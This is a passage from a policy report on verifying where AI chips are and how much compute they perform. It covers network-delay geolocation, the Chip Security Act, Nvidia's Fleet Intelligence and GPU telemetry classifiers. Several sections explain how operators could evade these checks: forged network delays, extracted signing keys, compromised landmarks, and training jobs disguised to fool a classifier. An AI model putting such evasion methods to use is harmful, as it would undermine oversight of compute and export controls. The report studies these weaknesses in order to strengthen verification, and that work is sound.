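A measurement from one landmark places the chip inside a circle, and measurements from several landmarks place it where all the circles overlap. Suppose two landmarks are 1,000 km apart and measurements show that the chip is within 600 km of each. The overlap is a lens about 200 km wide and 660 km long, much smaller than either circle. A third landmark off to one side could shrink the overlap further.

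The circles are usually much larger than they need to be because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. IAPS describes a possible route from Moscow to New York that passes through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki. The route covers 11,050 km, although the two cities are about 7,500 km apart. Delays can also have little to do with distance. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai and 349 milliseconds between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times farther from Seoul.

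Landmarks can partly correct for this by timing messages to each other, since they know the distances between them. *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposes using these measurements to draw a curve giving the greatest likely distance for each delay, with about 95% of the measured pairs below it. Each landmark would then send the chip about 20 messages in a row and use the fastest reply, which is least affected by congestion. Other methods estimate the single most likely position. O'Gara and colleagues cite one by Kohls and Diaz that starts from a guess and adjusts it step by step until it fits all the estimated distances as well as possible.

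These estimates are more precise than the simple circles but less secure. About 5% of the landmark pairs behind the curve are farther apart than the curve allows, so the curve can't guarantee a maximum distance as the speed of light does. The curve also assumes that the operator's connection is no faster than the public internet. IAPS notes that a private fibre line would break this assumption, and it found no published calculation of how far off the estimate could then be. The simple limit based on the speed of light in fibre would still hold, because light travels no faster in a private line than in a public one.

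Adding different delays for different landmarks can also shift the estimated position, even though it can't shrink any of the circles. IAPS cites experiments by Gill and colleagues in which added delays moved the estimate by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) describes more precise forgeries, accurate to a few tens of kilometres, that combined added delays with artificially shortened ones. The delays could be shortened because ordinary network tests don't protect the integrity of the timing. Requiring a signed answer to an unpredictable number removes that weakness.

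An attacker could also target the landmarks. In work that IAPS cites, one who controlled a third of them could move the estimated position by about 700 km. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) proposes a method designed to give correct results even if a large share of participants are dishonest.

### What the tests have found

*Location Verification for AI Chips* reports accuracy of about 100 km in two earlier studies that weren't about AI chips, one with 80 landmarks in Europe and the other with 450 in the United States. Developers have since demonstrated a version of the method on Nvidia's H100, using servers rented from Google's cloud, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, call this prototype "rudimentary". Neither account gives a measured error. CAIS Action Fund's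 *The Chip Security Act*, a page arguing for the US bill of that name, puts the method's precision at about 50 miles (80 km) but doesn't say what measurement this comes from.

The most detailed measurements on AI hardware come from Alpay and Alpay, who tested rented machines with other Nvidia chips. For a B200, 169 measuring stations around the world responded, and the researchers discarded one that reported a physically impossible time. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of its advertised data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. An older V100, with no reliable station nearby, was placed within 270 km. In a test with only 30 responding stations, on a machine advertised as being in Sofia, the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. This test ruled out nine of the 11 false locations but accepted Reykjavik.

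The number and position of the landmarks therefore seem to matter more than the model of chip. For the B200, one station recorded a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which by itself put the machine within 79 km of that station. The 44 km figure is the distance to the site the provider advertised, and the researchers didn't visit to confirm the machine was there. They also timed replies from the host machine's network connection, not signed replies from the GPU. These are therefore good tests of the network measurements but not of a complete system, and nobody was trying to deceive the researchers.

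Location checks need to be more accurate near some borders. The blog post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* gives the example of Seoul, which is about 38 km from North Korea. A landmark in Seoul would have to receive a reply within 0.38 milliseconds to rule out a chip across the border. To rule out a chip in China, 390 km away, it could allow 3.9 milliseconds. But a typical round trip between Microsoft's two South Korean data-centre regions takes 10 milliseconds, which corresponds to 1,000 km. A landmark in one region would therefore raise many false alarms about chips in the other.

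The post suggests comparing the signed reply with an ordinary unsigned one from the same internet address. Congestion affects both, so the difference should be little more than the time needed to sign. If the signed reply took an extra 20 milliseconds, the chip might be up to 2,000 km from the machine at that address. This method reduces false alarms, but only if the operator doesn't interfere with the unsigned replies. The post proposes checking them against other machines nearby.

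A simpler way to reduce false alarms is to repeat the test over several hours or days and act only if the chip fails consistently. This helps with temporary congestion, but not with a route that is always slow.

### What it would cost

IAPS estimated that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It expected a few dozen landmarks to be enough to catch smuggled chips, with each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At the highest prices, 36 landmarks would cost about $810,000 over three years, which fits the estimate if that many landmarks are enough and the firmware costs little.

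Later estimates are much higher. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware alone would cost up to $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The landmark figure matches Transformer's report of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. Renting cloud servers, as the H100 demonstration did, could lower the cost. Even the higher figure is small for a large chipmaker, but it doesn't cover the staff needed to investigate alarms.

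*Tracking AI Chips* (Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more cautious. It calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and says the shortcomings of location verification have received too little attention, but concludes that timing replies would produce useful leads and make smuggling more expensive.

### When the key leaves the chip

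The signature ties the reply to the chip only as long as nobody can use the key anywhere else. Forwarding the challenge to a distant chip doesn't help an operator while the key stays inside that chip, because the extra distance adds delay. But if someone extracts the key, another machine at the declared site can reply on time with a valid signature while the real chip works elsewhere.

The server's CPU introduces a similar risk, because GPUs generally can't carry out the exchange with a landmark themselves and rely on the CPU to do it. The *Location Verification for AI Chips* plan says the CPU must pass on only messages that the GPU has signed, and must not be able to copy the GPU's credentials or use them remotely. Newer products that combine a CPU and GPU make this easier because the two are physically close.

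*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that better physical protection for the key would make location checks much more trustworthy than they are on current chips. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, would instead identify the chip by a hardware fingerprint. Before a chip is sold, its maker would run a special program on it with many random inputs and record the results. A landmark would later send the chip one of those inputs and check the result and the time it took. Each input would be used only once, so that nobody could replay an old answer.

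In a test on 24 H200 chips, a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match from two runs identified it every time. This is encouraging for a first attempt, but 24 chips is a very small sample.

The timing is a more serious problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which the landmark has to subtract from the total to find the travel time. A 1% variation in the running time would be 29 milliseconds, equivalent to 2,900 km of distance. Tee and Happel recognise that an inconsistent running time, or a faster way to run the program, could hide the fact that the chip had been moved. For now, the fingerprint is better for identifying a chip than for locating it.

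### Chips that don't answer

A chip can't respond while it is in a shipping crate, in a warehouse or switched off. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method therefore can't detect a diversion between export and installation. If a smuggled chip never connects to a landmark, its failure to respond is the only sign of a problem.

Many chips with honest owners will also fail to respond. Some data centres that do sensitive work have no outside connection, and ordinary firewalls block the incoming messages unless the owner changes the settings. Chips also break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, an operator with 20,000 chips would replace about 90 a year, and those chips would stop responding.

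A chip that doesn't respond to a landmark may be switched off, or it may be training a model offline. Training requires a connection to the other chips in the cluster but not to the internet, so the landmark gets no response in either case. The difference matters for a compute report because a chip that is switched off adds nothing to the training total.

The *Location Verification for AI Chips* plan would require owners to report resales and retirements, so that the verifier knows which chips are expected to stop responding. It also discusses making chips slow down or stop working after failed checks, but only once extensive testing has shown the system to be accurate and secure, because a network fault could otherwise shut down a data centre that had broken no rules.

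### Faking thousands of chips

The usual reply to these weaknesses is that faking the locations of thousands of chips is much harder than faking a few. This is clearly true of extracting keys, which an attacker would have to do chip by chip. Scale adds less difficulty when the attacker interferes with the network, since one connection can serve a whole building.

A registry of where each chip should be would make large-scale network deception harder too. IAPS argues that an operator would then need to obtain many chips registered within a few hundred kilometres of where it wanted to use them and keep all their measurements plausible over time, which it thinks would be impractical for most actors other than states. Machines could also regularly confirm that their neighbours are still nearby. An expert quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern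 For Chips* says that anyone relocating one machine would then have to move all its neighbours as well.

The argument from scale is especially strong for training totals. At 40% utilisation, 100 hidden H100s would take about eight years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's main threshold, and 1,000 would take about 293 days. An operator hiding an entire run of that size would therefore have to fake the locations of many hundreds of H100s, or fewer of a faster chip. Hiding fewer chips could still matter if the declared total was already just below a threshold.

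### Inspections, returned chips and declarations

A verifier can also check location without timing anything. Avellar and Grunewald compare six methods that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, could introduce within about a year. They rate the methods' effectiveness using their own judgement.

| Method | Effectiveness | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting the site | High | Slow and expensive, and staff can stage what inspectors see |
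| Asking for randomly chosen chips back | High | Needs secure storage and trained staff to receive them |
| Timing replies from landmarks | High | Works only for chips that are on and connected |
| Watching through fixed cameras | Medium | An operator could substitute false video |
| Directing staff on a live video tour | Medium | Same risk, though unpredictable instructions reduce it |
| Tracing shipping documents | Low | Forgery and hidden ownership |

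A site visit can fail, even though it seems the most reliable check. For example, in 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working copies of servers, with labels and serial numbers, to stand in for machines already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether the equipment works, and suggest signed proof from a powered-on chip as a stronger check than a serial number.

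In a return check, BIS would choose serial numbers at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. Avellar and Grunewald think this would cause little disruption because data centres already remove and replace faulty chips.

CSET is less enthusiastic about returned chips, and rates timed replies as more robust than mail-in or video inspections. It considers timed replies, with inspections to follow up leads, the most robust and feasible approach. It finds timing more cost-effective than site visits in the long run because it scales better. A landmark can check thousands of chips a day, while an inspector has to travel to each site. But if policymakers go ahead, CSET would let each responsible organisation choose its own method at first, and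 BIS could decide after a test period whether to require a particular one. For a timing system, CSET would have an independent, BIS-certified organisation run the landmarks to avoid conflicts of interest.

A sworn declaration costs less than any of these, since the owner only signs a statement of where its chips are. CAIS Action Fund points out that, for sites without an outside connection, the proposed Chip Security Act would accept on-site audits or certifications from US-based companies that keep secure control of the chips. A declaration makes it easier to punish a company that lies, which may be enough for a well-known firm with a lot to lose. But it gives a verifier no independent evidence, so it won't help much if the verifier already doubts the operator's compute report.

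### What a confirmed location adds to a compute report

Suppose all 20,000 chips in a report reply quickly enough to place them within 50 km of the declared site. This is good evidence that they are in the right area, but a circle of that size can contain dozens of data centres. To identify the building, the verifier would need a landmark inside or very close to it, or an inspector. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* notes that a landmark very close to the chip can make the measurement highly precise.

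The check can also expose double counting. If operators in Norway and Singapore both list the same chip, the chip can't reply quickly to landmarks in both countries at almost the same time. The verifier can then ask which operator has it.

A location check doesn't show how much work the chips did or who the work was for. A timed reply, like an attestation report, looks the same whether the chip is training a model or idle. A company in China can also rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and the check will correctly place those chips in Malaysia.

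## The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The US Congress is close to requiring checks on where exported AI chips end up through the Chip Security Act, a bill that lawmakers first introduced in May 2025. Nvidia already offers Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that can estimate which country a chip is in, and has begun to require some cloud companies outside the United States to use it. The bill is about smuggling, and Nvidia built the software mainly to help customers keep their chips running, but a verifier of compute reports could use parts of both.

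### How the bill changed

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version of the Chip Security Act, S. 1705. Eight House members introduced the House version, H.R. 3447, on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Its sponsors include Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat.

The original text of the Chip Security Act gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on covered chips before export. It allowed any software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanism, without naming specific ones. In July 2025 a draft replacement, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the deadline to a year and listed the kinds of mechanism that would count.

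The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. The committee's announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), describes a requirement for the Commerce Department to establish security mechanisms for advanced chips "we export abroad", but gives no deadlines or methods. In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding a much longer text to the annual defence bill.

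| | Introduced, May 2025 | Draft, July 2025 | Amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Advanced chips in listed export-control categories, and computers containing them | Same, but Commerce may narrow it to AI data-centre products | Similar categories, data-centre products only, without CPUs or network switches |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year, with a report after 210 days and draft rules after 270 |
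| What a check must show | The chip's location | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" |
| Accepted methods | Not specified | Site audits, company certifications, timed replies, or others that Commerce accepts | Same, or a combination |
| Diversion and tampering | Licence holders must report credible information | Same | Commerce may require a report when a check fails |
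| Further mechanisms | Commerce studies them and must require any it finds appropriate | Same, with a narrower study | Commerce studies them repeatedly and may require them |

For compute reports, the most important change is in what a check must show. Destinations of concern are countries under a US arms embargo, plus any that Commerce adds. A timed reply that places a chip somewhere in Japan would satisfy the June amendment because Japan is not a destination of concern, but an auditor would still not know which building to visit.

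Company certification gives a verifier even less. Under the June amendment, a US-headquartered company can periodically confirm that all its chips are accounted for, provided it keeps continuous and secure control over them, including their repair and disposal. The amendment calls these confirmations "attestations", but they are statements by the company and carry no signature from the chip. An American cloud company with a data centre in Norway could therefore comply without its chips sending any messages.

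The original bill required licence holders to tell Commerce promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. The June amendment is weaker because it only permits Commerce to write a reporting rule, but that rule could be broader, since a failed check could trigger a report even without other evidence of diversion. The amendment allows reasonable time to recheck or repair the mechanism first, which should remove many false alarms from broken chips and slow networks.

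If the president signed the June text on 31 December 2026, Commerce's report would be due in late July 2027, its draft rules in late September and its final rule by the end of the year. The schedule is tight for a system nobody has run at scale. Commerce could use only techniques that were feasible and appropriate on the day of enactment, so a better method invented in 2027 would have to wait for a later review. These reviews would begin within two years and continue annually for three more years. Commerce could then take up to two more years to turn a finding into a requirement.

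Commerce could also waive the requirements if it found that they unduly burdened US competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and that its other export-control powers hadn't done enough about competition from foreign chips that the rules don't cover. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

The most useful provision for compute accounting is probably the one in the June amendment that lets Commerce keep a list of exported chips, with the location and current user of each. Commerce can demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, selling, guarding or transferring the chips. A verifier could compare the list with an operator's report to help find chips the operator left out. But the list is optional, and Huizenga's text doesn't provide for sharing it with the authorities that receive compute reports.

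### Chips inside the United States

In every version, the duty begins when a chip goes abroad or changes hands there. The June amendment makes this explicit by stating that nothing in it directs Commerce to apply the requirements to chips in the United States. A US firm's domestic data centres are therefore outside the bill. The bill would cover the 20,000-chip cluster from the earlier example if the company shipped the chips to Norway, but not if the cluster were in Texas.

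The requirement seems not to cover chips that arrived abroad before the final rule and stay with the same owner, because it applies to products that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. Commerce's power to keep records is wider. It covers any product that "has been exported", so an old chip could appear on the list without ever having to pass a location check.

### Whether the bill covers workloads

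Workload verification means checking what type of job a chip is doing, such as training or inference. In the earlier example, misreporting the type of job changed the training total by a factor of five.

No version of the bill requires workload verification. The introduced bill does list "workload verification methods" among the things for Commerce to assess, next to ways of modifying illegally acquired chips. Commerce would have had to consider any national security or foreign policy objective it thought appropriate in the assessment and, within two years, require the mechanisms it judged suitable. The assessment could therefore have led to a mandate without another vote in Congress. The July draft appears to delete the phrase, judging by how it renumbers the list, and the June amendment doesn't contain it.

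*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), similarly describes telemetry and slowing chips down as more invasive measures that a draft of the bill puts off until after a feasibility study. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reports that other policy experts feared location tracking would eventually lead to more intrusive controls on chips.

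That fear was reasonable for the introduced bill but is less justified for the June amendment. Commerce may still examine "any other method" of preventing unauthorised use, which could include workload verification, but it could require workload verification only by presenting it as an improvement to a system for detecting diversion. The amendment also tells Commerce to prioritise reducing risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity, and does not direct it to require a kill switch or anything else that hinders a chip's operation.

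### Where the bill stands

The bill's best chance of becoming law is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. The House passed its version of the NDAA by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. A week earlier, the Senate had failed to begin debate on its own version. *Tech* (2026), an article republished by Senator Jim Banks's office, reported that Senate leaders planned to include the Chip Security Act in the NDAA along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more control over chip sales to countries such as China, and the MATCH Act would press US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

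By November the Senate version contained all three bills. The White House had discussed them with lawmakers but hadn't endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). People familiar with the talks told Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bills needed to enter the final package, and that the bills had undergone "minimal changes".

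As of early December 2026, the Chip Security Act isn't law. Both chambers still have to pass the package and the president has to sign it, but this will probably happen soon, since Congress has passed a defence authorisation every year for half a century. The June amendment is the best available guide to the bill's content, but the final wording could differ because the negotiators also had a Senate text to work from.

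### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The sponsors had argued since 2025 that the technology already existed.

Foster says Nvidia privately agreed with the sponsors. According to Infobae, he told *MIT Technology Review* that in technical discussions of the bill's requirements, Nvidia's representatives said that of course the company could meet them, but never put this in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment, so Foster is the only source for the exchange.

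Some public evidence also supports him. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". Two people with direct knowledge told Reuters that Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips across its data centres for security. Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology have endorsed the bill, according to an NBC News report quoted in Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. These companies might also expect to profit from the bill.

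Trade associations want the technology to be "validated at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect. CAIS Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because the associations oppose the deployment that could validate it. Both sides have a point. A prototype on a few H100s shows that a chip can answer a timed challenge, but not how many honest owners would fail the test each month. Google's example is also easier than the general case, because Google owns both the chips and the network and has no reason to deceive itself.

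But the bill doesn't depend on timed replies. An owner can use site audits or, if it qualifies, company certification, and both are ordinary business practices. The June amendment also limits Commerce to feasible techniques, so the requirement seems unlikely to be infeasible, although it could be expensive or unreliable.

Opponents also worry about foreign competition. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions under US export rules. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He fears that chip buyers will also avoid American products, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. That growth came before any of the three bills was law, so it is weak evidence of the effect of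 location checks. If buyers do switch, though, verification would suffer as well as American sales, because a verifier can't use Nvidia's certificates to check a Huawei chip.

Foster wants to go further than the Chip Security Act, which would let officials learn that a chip was in the wrong country but give them no way to stop it from working. He plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. Because a chip couldn't work without a licence, the plan would probably run into the same objections as a kill switch. For checking a compute report, such a system could in principle show which chips had permission to run and when. That would limit how long they could have worked, but wouldn't show what they did.

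### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an optional service for data-centre owners. It is now generally available and free to owners and operators of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and to cloud customers who rent them.

The operator installs an agent, a small background program, on each server and enrols it with Nvidia's service. According to Nvidia, the agent reads:

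- GPU activity, including utilisation, memory bandwidth and any slowdowns
- power draw and temperature
- errors in memory and in the links between chips
- the server's hardware, drivers, firmware and network connections

The agent sends these readings to Nvidia's cloud service, where the operator can view them on a dashboard for the whole fleet or for one site. The agent can read the machine's state but can't change its settings. Nvidia also gathers anonymous data on faults across all its customers and plans to use it to predict failures.

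These readings cover more of a compute report than anything in the Chip Security Act. A record of which GPUs were busy, how heavily and for how long can be used to check the duration and utilisation terms of the hardware formula. However, Nvidia's documents describe a service for the operator, with no separate access for an outside verifier. Operators can download an inventory report as a spreadsheet file, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*. A verifier who received this file from the operator would have to trust that nobody had edited it, so getting the data directly from Nvidia would be better.

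### How the service establishes identity and country

Fleet Intelligence checks each chip's identity using the remote attestation described earlier. The agent runs this check once a day, or on request, through Nvidia's verification service.

Fleet Intelligence attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. It can monitor Hopper chips such as the H100 but doesn't attest them, even though the hardware is capable of it. The signature covers the firmware measurements but not the activity readings. Passing attestation therefore shows that the chip is genuine, but the verifier still has to trust the software on the operator's server for the utilisation figures.

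The country check is harder to assess because Nvidia's technical documents contain almost nothing about it. They do describe a "compute zone", which groups servers by physical or cloud location. Nvidia's *Usage*, the agent's manual, describes the zone as an optional label that the operator types in at enrolment and can later overwrite. Chips listed in a zone called "Oslo" may therefore be somewhere else.

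Before the launch, an Nvidia official said the software would estimate a chip's location from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers and would use the chip's confidential-computing features, according to TRT World. Nvidia planned to start with Blackwell and was looking at ways to support older chips. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* reports that the estimate can indicate which country a chip is in. Neither article gives an error rate or explains what happens near a border.

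### Who can switch it off

The operator can at any time stop the Fleet Intelligence agent, withdraw a server from the service, or choose which parts of the machine the agent monitors. A withdrawn server sends nothing to Nvidia until the operator enrols it again. The operator also sets how long the service keeps its data. These controls are sensible in a maintenance tool, but a verifier would want the operator to have almost none of them.

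Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects, which helps build trust between Nvidia and its customers. The published code gives a verifier less assurance, because the operator controls the server and could be running a modified version. According to Nvidia's *User Interface Guide*, the dashboard shows servers whose GPUs the operator has enrolled, so an operator with 25,000 chips could enrol 20,000 and the dashboard would still look complete.

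### From optional tool to requirement

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that some foreign "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) would have to use Fleet Intelligence. The software would verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by BIS, the US export-control agency. Nvidia also promised to visit customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

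This requirement makes it more informative when a server stops reporting. When the service is optional, a server might stop reporting because the customer has lost interest. If a contract requires reporting, Nvidia can ask for an explanation. But the operator keeps the same technical control as before, and TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* points out that Nvidia hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what the penalties are.

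Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That would be enough for five clusters like the one in the earlier example, but it is less than a fifth of what Huawei shipped in China in six months. The figure comes from Nvidia alone, and it doesn't show how many of the chips are Hoppers, which the service can't attest, or how many are in the countries where smuggling is most likely.

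The requirement came two weeks after a new federal rule on remote access. According to IANS, the Commerce Department announced on 16 November that it would restrict access to sensitive US technology through data centres in third countries, because a company that can't buy a chip might otherwise rent one there. Nvidia said it would implement the rule and supports legislation to give it a firmer legal basis. Location checks alone can't enforce such a rule, because the chip is where it's allowed to be and only the customer is barred. Commerce would need to know who is using the chip, which is closer to what a compute verifier needs than the chip's location is.

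### What the Senate hearing showed about a maker's checks

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), presented Fleet Intelligence as technology "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". A year earlier, Nvidia had confirmed that the software could identify which country a chip was in but hadn't said whether it would be useful against smuggling. Huang also told the senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that government and industry would have to work together.

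Much of the hearing was about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer. US authorities are investigating unproven allegations that it smuggled Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export-control law and will cooperate, and Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that the company smuggled chips.

Whatever the investigation finds, Huang's account shows how a chip maker's inspection can fail. Computers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before a data centre installs them. Huang said Nvidia tried to inspect Megaspeed's shipments but got the impression that the company "didn't want us to look at all the boxes" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*). Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list.

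Fleet Intelligence wouldn't have helped with those boxes, since the chips inside had no power. Nvidia needed the customer's permission to look inside, and its main sanction was to refuse further sales, which doesn't recover chips already sold. It also had a commercial reason to be patient with a customer buying billions of dollars' worth of its products. Nvidia would have a similar conflict of interest if a verifier of compute reports left the checking to it.

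It isn't clear who was in charge of the checks. Lawmakers said Huang had described Teter as responsible for export compliance, but Teter told them he wasn't. Nvidia is now creating the post of chief compliance officer.

### Which claims each could support

The Chip Security Act could give a verifier independent information about which chips an operator has abroad. Fleet Intelligence could provide much more information about how the operator uses them, but mostly through software the operator controls. The table applies the June 2026 text of the bill to the six claims in a compute report.

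| Claim | Chip Security Act | Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Which chips | Audits or company certifications of exported chips | Signed identity for enrolled Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips |
| Where they are | Evidence that they aren't in a forbidden country | An estimate of the country |
| For how long | Nothing | A history of activity while the agent runs |
| What kind of work | Nothing | No direct evidence |
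| How much work | Nothing | Utilisation readings without a chip's signature |
| Nothing left out | A list of exported chips to compare with the report, if Commerce keeps one | Nothing, because it shows only enrolled chips |

Suppose the 20,000 H100s are in Norway and the operator reports a 100-day training run. If Commerce kept a full list of exports, a verifier with access to it could notice that the operator had received 25,000 chips. Fleet Intelligence could show how busy the enrolled chips were during the run, but it couldn't attest their identities, because H100s are Hopper chips. If the same cluster were in Texas, the bill wouldn't help, and the verifier would have Fleet Intelligence data only if the operator chose to install the agent and share the results.

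## What chips record about their own use

Fleet Intelligence displays the kind of readings that GPUs have produced for years. Every Nvidia GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 reports the same nine readings through the Nvidia Management Library (NVML), a standard software interface, according to Rahman and Tajdari. A program can collect all nine once a second without measurably slowing the chip. They bear on claims about how long a chip worked, what kind of work it did and how much, which attestation and location checks don't settle.

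| Reading | What it measures |
|---|---|
| GPU utilisation | Share of the time in which at least one program was running on the chip |
| Memory utilisation | Share of the time in which the chip was reading or writing its memory |
| Memory used | Amount of memory that programs have reserved |
| Power draw | Electrical power, in watts |
| Temperature | Temperature of the chip, in °C |
| Processor clock | Speed at which the processing units step through their work |
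| Memory clock | Speed of the memory |
| Data sent | Traffic from the GPU to the rest of the server |
| Data received | Traffic from the rest of the server to the GPU |

None of these readings is a count of operations. Nvidia's GPU utilisation reading is the share of time that the chip is running any program, so it differs from U in the hardware formula, which is the share of the chip's peak rate that a job achieves. The server version of the H100 has 132 processing units that work in parallel. A program that ran continuously on just one of them would give a reading of 100% while using less than 1% of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

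Real training jobs use far more of the chip than that, but they can also show 100% while the arithmetic units are idle. Chips run small programs to exchange results with each other, and a chip counts as busy while such a program waits for a slower chip. If all 20,000 chips in the earlier example showed 100% for 100 days, the cluster could have done any amount of computation up to its capacity of 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

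Readings below their maximum lower that ceiling. A chip that was busy 90% of the time, with its clock at 80% of full speed, can have performed at most 72% of the operations it was capable of. For the whole cluster, that would be about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That limit could rule out an inflated claim, but it wouldn't show whether the run exceeded the 10²⁶ threshold.

Other counters come closer to measuring the compute that a developer would report. Nvidia's cluster management software can show how active the tensor cores are, which are the parts of the chip that multiply matrices. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which matrix multiplication made up over 90% of the floating-point operations in language models. The H100 also has internal counters for floating-point operations, according to a RAND report that *Hardware-Level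 Governance of AI Compute* cites. These counters, which engineers use to find out why a program is slow, were not designed to settle disputes with regulators.

### Telling training from other work

An operator can report all its chips and still understate its training compute by a factor of five, as in the earlier example, by reporting training as inference. Software that recognises training would help to catch this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) reports that earlier classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody had systematically tested them against operators who tried to disguise their work.

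Rahman and Tajdari published such a test in June. They collected the nine readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. The runs covered 162 different workloads by the paper's main count, although its breakdown adds up to about 150. Of the 1,404 runs, 867 were training, and 421 of those were disguised as something else. The rest were 352 inference runs and 185 runs of other work, such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

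The researchers cut the readings into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each, such as average power draw, how much it varied, and whether it rose and fell in a regular rhythm. They then trained a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that vote on whether a window shows training. They tested it on whole runs they had held back, so no run was used both to build the classifier and to test it.

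The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Windows of only five seconds worked almost as well. The classifier was also at least 99.4% accurate when tested on a GPU model that the researchers had left out of its training data.

Much of the useful information is in the changes over time. A separate test on an H100 covered 286 ways of running models without training them. In 101 of these, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell in the range typical of training, so a rule using that ratio alone would wrongly flag about a third of the 286 as training.

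Disguised work was harder to detect. A classifier trained only on honest examples never caught some disguises. It caught them every time once the researchers added examples of them to the training data, but a regulator may not have examples of the disguises an operator invents. In a more useful test, the researchers therefore left each of 20 families of disguise out of the training data in turn. Detection averaged 92.2% and was below 90% for five families.

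The classifier did worst on disguises designed by someone who had studied an earlier version of it, catching 87% of one such family and 43% of the other. The 43% is a rough estimate because it comes from only three variants, but a verifier would still have good reason to keep its classifier secret and change it regularly.

The classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several GPUs, a result more relevant to large training runs. GPUs training a model together have to exchange results constantly, which makes the pattern harder to hide. But the tests used no more than eight GPUs in one server, and the largest model trained had 70 billion parameters. Rahman and Tajdari expect training across many servers to be just as recognisable, which is plausible but untested.

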